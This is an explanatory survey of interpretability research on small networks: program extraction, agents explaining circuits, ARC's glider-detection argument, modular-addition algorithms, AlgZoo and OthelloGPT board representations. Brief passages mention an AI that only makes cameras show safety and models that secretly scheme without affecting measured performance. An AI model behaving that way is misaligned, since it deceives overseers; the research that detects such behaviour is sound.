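$$s' = k \oplus x \oplus y, \qquad k' = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k + x + y > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

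where ⊕ is XOR and s′ is the output bit. The other bit, k, is the carry. Nobody had told MIPS to look for one.

The shape of the clusters doesn't determine which bits they stand for. Four clusters can be given two-bit labels in 24 ways, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The network would work just as well if it stored "no carry" instead of "carry", so k comes out as the familiar carry partly because MIPS selects for short code. The number of possible labelings also grows quickly, from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

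MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess a program from examples, solved 30 but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The benchmark contains only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so MIPS's failures were all in extracting the program. MIPS found the carry in base 2 but failed on addition in bases 3 through 7, and it also failed to extract a running maximum. Sometimes the states were too noisy to group correctly. In other tasks, such as finding the most common number so far, the network seems to store a continuous quantity, which doesn't form clusters.

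Unlike the other methods, a successful extraction produces a program that can be proved correct. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers, not just the tested ones. The proof applies only to the program, so the network could still make mistakes on longer inputs. Michaud and colleagues proposed extending MIPS to transformers and larger networks, but a transformer has no single state that stores all its information from earlier inputs, so the clustering step would need a substitute.

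### Language models as interpreters

Goodfire, the company where several of VPD's developers work, divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. More recent work has automated the last two steps with language models. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent (a language model that can write and run code) and had it explain circuits.

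The agent sees a few inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's components, but no description of the task. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and runs it. If the result refutes the proposal, it tries again, up to three times.

The test set contains 84 small transformers with known internal programs. One of them outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so for c, x, a it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its MLP marks each "x", and an attention head then averages the marks. The mark is a helper that the agent should find without a hint.

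Khan and colleagues tried four language models as the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at choosing a component's role from five categories (79%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at describing the overall task (83%). Written descriptions of individual components were worse, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partially correct.

The stronger models mostly proposed roles that fitted what they had observed, but made mistakes when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error. Khan and colleagues suggest that better software tools would fix some of these problems.

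An agent's final answer is a poor measure of the work behind it. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used the same Claude model as the specialized agent on 31 tasks and described the task correctly as often (77%). But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked from the examples alone, without loading the network.

A harder trial used a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3, also with 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly, GPT-5.4 described 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described 1. Gemini often treated being able to read a value at a component as proof that the component mattered. Earlier work had already found all these circuits, so the trials measure how well agents explain a circuit, not whether they can find one.

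### Finding a glider

Researchers could also start from a regularity in a network's outputs, look for the reason behind it, and treat whatever the reason depends on as the helper. Paul Christiano (2022) describes this idea in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wants to tell whether an AI system predicts that people are safe or only that the cameras will show them as safe. Christiano replaces this question with a much simpler one about Conway's Game of Life.

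In this game, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further right and one further down.

Suppose that scientists don't know the rules of the game or what a glider looks like. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires whenever its cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, so they suspect that something travels from A to B.

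The scientists train a model to predict the sensor readings. Christiano supposes that the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, runs the game for 1,000 steps and outputs the resulting sensor readings. It therefore reproduces the surprising correlation, and the task is to find the glider inside the model.

Christiano begins with the crudest possible argument, which treats all cells as independent. If b(k) is the chance that exactly k of a cell's eight neighbors are alive, the share of live cells after one step is

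$$0.1\,[\,b(2)+b(3)\,] + 0.9\,b(3) = 0.1\,(0.149+0.033) + 0.9\,(0.033) \approx 0.048.$$

Repeating this gives less than 1% after two steps and almost nothing soon afterward. The estimate is poor because neighboring cells quickly become correlated and stable debris remains. More importantly, the argument makes A and B independent, so it can't explain the correlation between them.

The improved argument adds one chain of events. The five cells of a glider appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and the cells ahead of it are probably empty. If both happen on the right diagonal, the glider reaches A and then B 100 steps later, since it needs four steps for each of the 25 cells between them. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate for independent sensors.

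The argument also provides a detector. To classify a new case, the scientists check whether those five cells appeared and the path was clear. The argument covers the rest of the grid with one rough estimate of how many cells are alive, and leaves out the shapes of the debris and what other patterns do. The approach could therefore, in principle, find one helper without a full solution.

### Christiano's doubts

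A better argument would include several causes of the pattern. Besides gliders, A and B sometimes fire by coincidence, and an expanding pattern called an acorn might occasionally set off both. A detector that accepts every listed cause would accept these too. Coincidences are easy to exclude because they don't contribute to the correlation. To exclude acorns, Christiano proposes that the detector accept a new case only if every argument that explains more than 99.9% of the correlation covers it. If gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation, an argument that leaves out acorns still passes this threshold, so the detector rejects acorns.

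The opposite problem is that the detector would reject a real glider if it came from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The argument assumes that gliders appear by chance at the start, so it doesn't cover this case. Christiano suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which is the glider's passage rather than its origin, but he isn't sure that this will work.

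The last problem is special-casing. A new case always has some property that the training cases almost never have, such as a particular arrangement of 20 distant cells. The argument can then be split in two, "the arrangement is present and a glider travels from A to B" and "the arrangement is absent and a glider travels from A to B". The second half alone explains nearly the whole correlation in training but doesn't cover the new case, so the detector would reject everything. Christiano hopes to block this by ruling that an argument still covers a case if it never really uses the assumption that fails there, or by allowing only subsets of one original argument.

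A more basic limitation is that Christiano already knew about gliders and found the argument himself. The proposal needs a precise definition of what counts as such an argument, and an automatic way to search for one in networks whose rules nobody knows.

### What ARC did next

ARC has since turned to a goal that is easier to measure, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. In the glider example, sampling would mean running the grid and counting how often the pattern appears. This takes many runs because the pattern occurs only once in 10,000 steps, whereas the argument gives an estimate without running the grid. Comparing the two would score the argument without anyone having to judge whether it is insightful.

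*Low probability estimation* reports that the team moved to simpler networks with random weights. It also describes ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for anything sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. Random networks haven't learned any helpers, so this work is far from finding one like the glider. A later ARC overview still includes a tool for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", but marks it as optional. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director describes plans to push for explanations of network behavior that can reveal misalignment.

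*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises the objection that anyone searching for explanations has to decide what is worth explaining. Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance, so the search could miss it. This is a serious problem for ARC's purpose but a smaller one for finding helpers, which do contribute to performance.

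### Does finding a helper require understanding the rest?

Most of these methods don't require people to understand the rest of the network, although some have to process all of it.

| Method | What it has to reproduce | What researchers can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| sparse autoencoder | activations at one layer | every other layer |
| transcoders and attribution graph | outputs of the MLPs | how attention works, and how features combine |
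| parameter decomposition | the network's output, using few of its weights | what most subcomponents do |
| MIPS | every state and output | nothing |
| agent given a circuit | nothing | everything outside the circuit |
| search for an argument | one correlation | whatever doesn't contribute to it |

MIPS finds a helper only as part of a full solution. If noise corrupts a few entries in its table, MIPS may produce no program, even when the carry is clearly visible in the clusters. A method that didn't have to recover the whole program could still report the carry.

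Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder using only the activations of the layer it reconstructs, but they still have to intervene on the full network to find out whether the network uses a particular feature.

The princess example shows that a researcher may be able to find a helper from a small part of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues call the graph of six subcomponents mechanistically unfaithful. That is true of the graph as an account of the whole prediction, because it leaves out at least 144 parts that help suppress other predictions. But the six included the route that carries "female", and removing one subcomponent of that route from the full model changed "her" to "his". For a claim about that one helper, this test matters more than whether the omitted parts have an explanation.

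## What do small trained networks compute on the way to an answer?

Some networks are small enough for researchers to work out a helper directly from the weights. The best-known example is a network trained on modular addition, which means finding the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number P. On a clock, P is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

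### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible questions. Each number is a separate token without digits, so there is nothing to carry, and nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56.

The network learned to place the numbers on circles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The network stores this point as two coordinates, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b. Write α for the angle of a and β for the angle of b. The network adds them with the standard trigonometric identities:

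$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta.$$

These two values are the helpers. For each possible answer c, at the angle γ = w_k c, the last step combines them into a score:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos\gamma\,\cos(\alpha+\beta) + \sin\gamma\,\sin(\alpha+\beta).$$

The weights already contain cos γ and sin γ, so this is just a weighted sum of the helpers. It equals 1 for the right answer and is less than 1 for every other c.

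In principle, a single frequency is enough to identify the answer. Since 113 is prime, every possible answer has its own angle, so the helpers at one frequency hold all 6.82 bits of the answer. But the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so a tiny error could put it ahead. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The extra frequencies add no Shannon information, but they make the right answer much easier to tell from the wrong ones. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 2.6.

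The network's weights and activations fit this account closely. The map from the MLP's neurons to the output consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the map's size. Along these directions, the predicted waves explain 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations. A simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons.

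Interventions show that the network uses these directions. When Nanda and colleagues removed them from the MLP's activations, the loss (the error that training minimizes) rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing among the 113 answers at random. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also clearly raised the loss. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut it by 70%, so the rest of the network's output is apparently noise that slightly worsens its answers.

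The helpers also appeared well before their effects were visible in the outputs. The network first memorized its training questions, then built up the waves between about 1,400 and 9,400 epochs while its loss on new questions stayed high. It started to get new questions right only after that, as the memorized answers faded.

Similar helpers seem to appear in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same kind of trigonometric identities in an image-generating diffusion model trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

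### The clock and the pizza

The identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this because its weights also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, using P = 59. They call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock. The network with constant attention learned a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

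The Pizza starts with the same circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between them is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, measured clockwise from the top. The point halfway between them is at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. For 9 and 4, which have the same sum, the halfway point is on the opposite side, at 195°, but doubling gives 390°, which is also 30°. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza. Finding the right pair of slices takes only an absolute value, not a multiplication, and an absolute value is easy for an MLP to compute.

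The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their halfway point at the center. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both end up there, although their sums are 8 and 10. With P = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the score is then very small for every answer:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

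To tell the two apart, Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on the others. The standard transformer was 100% accurate with three circles.

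The constant-attention network also had circles that contributed little to its answers. Each of its three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency, where numbers that are almost opposite on the main circle lie close together. A companion could therefore compensate for the main circle's weakness, but the three companions alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions were useful early in training and then lost their role. If so, researchers can still find a helper computation long after the network has stopped using it.

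| Quantity | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| each input as a point on a circle | used | used |
| point halfway between the inputs | not needed | used |
| cosine and sine of the sum's angle | full strength for every pair | weak if the inputs are nearly opposite |

A probe could therefore find the sum's angle in both networks without showing which procedure produced it. Networks also differ in the frequencies they use. Zhong and colleagues found some networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza procedure in parallel, and others that didn't use circles.

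### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is also the basis of Lowry-Duda's encoding of numbers as remainders. By this theorem, a sum's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine the sum modulo 91. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer is 10, because it is the only number below 91 that appears in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on.

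A neuron that follows a wave can narrow down the answer in a similar way. With P = 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. With P = 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly, so the neuron responds to a looser set of numbers, strongly to some and more weakly to others. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each frequency fails to rule out some wrong answers, but only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

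They also prove how many frequencies this takes. For randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln P - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For P = 113, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin above 10%. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five. McCracken and colleagues also trained networks with many values of P and found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of P in Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs. The exceptions are MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, which use about P/2 frequencies.

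This doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues, because the shared algorithm by design leaves out how the weights compute each wave, which is where the two procedures differ. Many networks use the sets of candidate answers as helpers, but only some use the halfway point. A researcher who wants to intervene on a particular network still needs to know which procedure it uses.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) made an earlier attempt at unification by extending the idea of rotation to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, later researchers examined networks trained under identical conditions on rearrangements and found that the networks used cosets instead of rotations. McCracken and colleagues hope that approximate cosets will cover both cases, but they have shown this only for modular addition.

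### The second-largest of ten numbers

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. One of them, with 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is trained to output the position of the second-largest. It is correct on 95.3% of sequences whose numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

It is a recurrent network with a state h of 16 neurons, which all start at zero. At each step it receives one number x:

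$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_{10}.$$

The answer is the position with the highest score. After rescaling the neurons, ARC noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14, and that the weights between them are all close to 1 or −1. With n′ for a neuron's new value, they compute approximately

$$n_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4), \qquad n_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4).$$

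The sum n₂ + n₄ always equals the running maximum, which is the largest number so far (or 0 if none was positive). This is true at the start, when both are zero. If the sum is R before the network reads the next number x, then afterwards neuron 2 holds R and neuron 4 holds ReLU(x − R), which equals max(x, R) − R. Their sum is max(x, R), the new running maximum. Neuron 2 alone holds the running maximum from one step earlier.

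Michaud and colleagues' program extractor failed on a running maximum, but here it follows from a handful of weights. Three more neurons build on it:

$$n_6' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x), \quad n_7' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x), \quad n_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x).$$

Since ReLU(m − x) = max(m, x) − x, each of these neurons outputs a maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole sequence so far. Neuron 6's maximum leaves out the previous number, because neuron 2 is one step behind. In neuron 1, the combination n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ equals neuron 6's maximum from the previous step, so neuron 1's maximum leaves out the number two steps back.

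With these weights rounded to whole numbers, the sequence 2, 7, 5, 3 gives the following values:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The last row contains three of the four maxima with one number left out:

| Number left out | Largest remaining | Where it can be read |
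|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | not in these five neurons |
| 7 | **5** | neuron 1 plus the latest number (2 + 3) |
| 5 | 7 | neuron 6 plus the latest number (4 + 3) |
| 3 | 7 | neuron 2 |

Leaving out any number but the largest doesn't change the maximum. Leaving out the largest lowers the maximum to the second-largest value, so the smallest of the four maxima is 5, and the required position is where 5 occurs. With ten numbers, the same method uses ten maxima. ARC built a network by hand that computes all of them with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate. The maxima can't go below zero, which can hide the second-largest number when fewer than two of the ten are positive, as happens in about 1% of random sequences.

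### Why this isn't yet an explanation

ARC doesn't claim to understand the 432-weight network. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so the method of picking out a few strong weights doesn't work on them. The trained network has 16 neurons and the hand-built one has 22, so it can't be an exact copy, and ARC hasn't matched most of its neurons to anything in the hand-built design. The derivation also treats weights near 1 as exactly 1. The resulting errors grow as one neuron builds on another, and nobody has worked out how much they matter.

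ARC most wants an explanation to yield a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from running it on examples. A very crude one is that a network choosing among ten positions should be right 10% of the time. A good one would come close to 95.3%, so it would also have to account for the network's errors.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. The 432-weight network needs about 2,900 multiplications per sequence, so running it on 1,000 random sequences takes about 2.9 million and gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to get at least as close with the same number of multiplications. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the estimate's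 squared error over the resulting networks. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

### The 40-bit explanation

The stricter test is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much of the network's performance still looks like a coincidence:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise in the explanation} + \text{surprise left once the explanation is known}.$$

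A check that was equally likely to pass or fail counts as one bit. A match between two numbers to within one part in 2¹¹ counts as 11 bits, because such a close match is unlikely by chance. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select it, which is roughly how much training narrowed down the possible weights.

ARC did this for the smallest version of the task, a network with two neurons and 10 weights that finds the second-largest (that is, the smaller) of two numbers. A version with whole-number weights shows how it works. After the first number, x₀, one neuron holds ReLU(x₀) and the other ReLU(−x₀), so together they preserve its size and sign. After the second number, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between the two numbers, and its sign shows which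 is smaller. This difference is the only helper the network needs, and this version is always right.

The trained network is wrong about once in 13,000 cases. The difference between its two scores has the form

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. The other two lie along the line x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients have to be almost equal.

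| Step | Surprise |
|---|---|
| signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| which coefficient is larger, in four regions | 4 bits |
| coefficients equal to within one part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 bits |
| the accuracy, once all this is known | about 0 bits |
| **total** | **about 40 bits** |

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization that training did, since making the coefficients nearly equal probably took some optimization. But this number is a judgment, so "fully understood" is less exact here than the arithmetic makes it seem. The same analysis predicts that the network misclassifies about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate.

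Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the checks would then take more bits than the weights contain. ARC was able to handle a network with four neurons and 32 weights by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. This network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's estimate roughly matched the result from sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network. The next network it studied closely was the one with 432 weights.

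### Readers' attempts and later work

ARC challenged others to find a mechanistic estimate for the 432-weight network that matches sampling. Under the post, *AlgZoo*, one reader reported a formula for what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous state:

$$(W^{hh}h)_n \approx a_n(\delta)\,M + b_n(\delta)\max(S,0),$$

where M is the largest number so far, S the second-largest, and δ the number of steps since the largest one appeared. This fits with an R² of 0.992, though closer to 0.95 for some subsets.

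ARC's derived circuit predicts a formula of this kind. When one number is left out, the maximum of the rest is M, unless the number left out was the largest, in which case it is S. The coefficients should therefore depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The fit also covers neuron 8, which ARC's derivation does not. However, the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the formula, and hadn't examined the other neurons or how the network keeps track of positions.

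Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that interference from the eight smaller numbers causes the network's errors. Removing almost any neuron badly hurt performance, so the 11 unexplained neurons can't be dismissed as unimportant. Keane also found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. In a later comment, he described the final state as lying on a spiral, where the angle gives the position, with a smaller offset that depends on which of the two numbers came first. ARC replied that he seemed to be getting close, but that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce such correlations from the weights rather than observe them.

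A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. For given positions of the two largest numbers, the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable, so Keane could combine all the later steps into a single matrix. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the scores. When the second-largest comes first, one direction accounts for 87% to 93%.

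At the end of August, the abstract of *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton (2026), still described the networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

There has been more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a mechanistic method that is more efficient than sampling on wide networks. The method sends an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any particular input (ARC, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*). *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which introduces a public contest, says that these methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC plans to perfect them on random networks and then adapt them to each step of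 training. The contest page on AIcrowd, the co-organizer, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

### What is a helper worth without the rest?

Researchers who are optimistic about small networks can cite more than modular addition. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes rewriting small trained transformers as short, readable programs. The transformers all solved simple tasks and also worked on longer inputs than those in training, which makes a short program more likely to exist. These researchers can also count the maxima in the 432-weight network as real progress, because the maxima follow from the weights, explain why the task is possible with so few neurons, and led to a hand-built network that is more accurate than the trained one.

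ARC objects that interpretability researchers have put too much effort into understanding huge models partially and too little into understanding slightly complex ones fully. A list of helpers can always seem illuminating, but an accuracy estimate can be checked against the network's actual accuracy. The objection is fair here because the five neurons don't explain why the network fails on 4.7% of sequences. Anyone who wants to predict rare failures, as ARC does, needs that explanation.

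A mechanistic estimate is too strict a test of claims about helpers, though. The claim that neuron 1 holds a maximum with one number left out can be true even if nobody can calculate the network's accuracy. But the claim still lacks evidence that the network uses this maximum. The derivation covers the weights leading into the five neurons, not how the output depends on them, and Keane's ablations show only that removing a neuron harms performance. An interchange intervention on neuron 1 would test the claim much more directly.

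Modular addition comes close to satisfying both sides, since its helpers account for nearly everything the network does. It also has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can measure the network's accuracy exactly by trying them all. ARC argues that fully understanding language models practically requires fully understanding networks like those in *AlgZoo*. Finding a single helper in a language model doesn't require this, since Bushnaq and colleagues found their "female" route in a model about 150,000 times the size of the network that ARC can't yet explain.

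## Do game-playing and path-finding networks compute the board and the moves ahead?

Games have far more positions than a network could memorize, but a short program can compute the board after any list of moves. Researchers can therefore label every square for a probe, even if the network was never trained on those labels. The board also determines which moves are legal, so if researchers change a single disc in the network's internal board, they can predict exactly which moves should become legal or illegal.

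### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, and a list of moves shows only where the players put their discs, not the discs' current colors.

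Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists, made by choosing legal moves at random. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the input showed that square C4 is next to B4. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy with no games that open with C5, which excludes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the result.

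They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer. A small MLP probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares in the best layer, but on over 25% when used on an untrained network. This suggested that the trained network encodes the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

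| Labels | Probe | Accuracy, first layer tested | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| black, white, empty | small MLP | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear probe did poorly on the old labels because converting "mine" and "yours" to black and white requires a multiplication. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when m · t = 1, and a linear probe can't compute this product. It can still find the empty squares, which make up about 53% of the board. If it found these and guessed the color of the rest, its accuracy would be about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5%, close to what the linear probe achieved. Its poor result is therefore due more to the choice of labels than to whether the network tracks the board.

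*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with the new labels works even on a one-layer version of the network.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until their MLP probe's output changed for one square. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer.

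Both groups then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Errors without an intervention | Errors, MLP probe | Errors, linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| change a disc's color | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
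| remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The linear edit removes over 95% of the errors. Li and colleagues' method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where it reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain if the network only matches positions to ones it saw in training.

The board is an exact intermediate because labelling every disc "mine" or "yours" completely determines the legal moves. The edits show that the network uses the board. Researchers may be able to read it from one layer, but the edits had to change several layers to work well, and Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five. The residual stream still contains what earlier layers wrote, so later layers can go back to the old board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the stream to scratch paper on which several layers build the board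 while others are already using it.

### A board built from local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after every move, but a transformer can't do this for long. If the board after move 39 is complete at layer 5, the computation at move 40 can't use it until layer 6, so each update in the chain takes at least one more layer. Because the network has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, it has to compute most of each board directly from the moves.

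Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square stays filled once someone plays on it. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer copies information about which squares have been played on between positions, raising the accuracy of the probe for "empty" from 76.8% to 98.9%.

Working out who owns a disc is harder. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found a neuron that seems to handle one small part of this. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", that is, owned by the player who just moved. The four squares lie in a line, so this rule is often right, but it is wrong about D4 when D4 is empty. The rule is therefore a proxy, but the board that the network ends up with is an exact intermediate, so other parts of the network have to correct the rule's mistakes.

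In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons perform the next step, computing the legal moves from the board. For example, one might be active when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they used the neurons' average activations instead.

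To check individual rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of discs for each square, either of which makes a move there legal, and set the neurons for the first pattern to zero. On the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where only the first pattern was present, and in 8% of cases where only the second was. The neurons are thus fairly specific, but the network often has some other way to recognize the move. They also cite Maar's 2025 description of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow local rules.

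The board doesn't explain all of the network's behavior either. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues found that the correct legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. One possible reason is that an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, which makes emptiness a better proxy for legality. However, editing the board in this half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore make a quick estimate of the legal moves first and then use the board to refine it.

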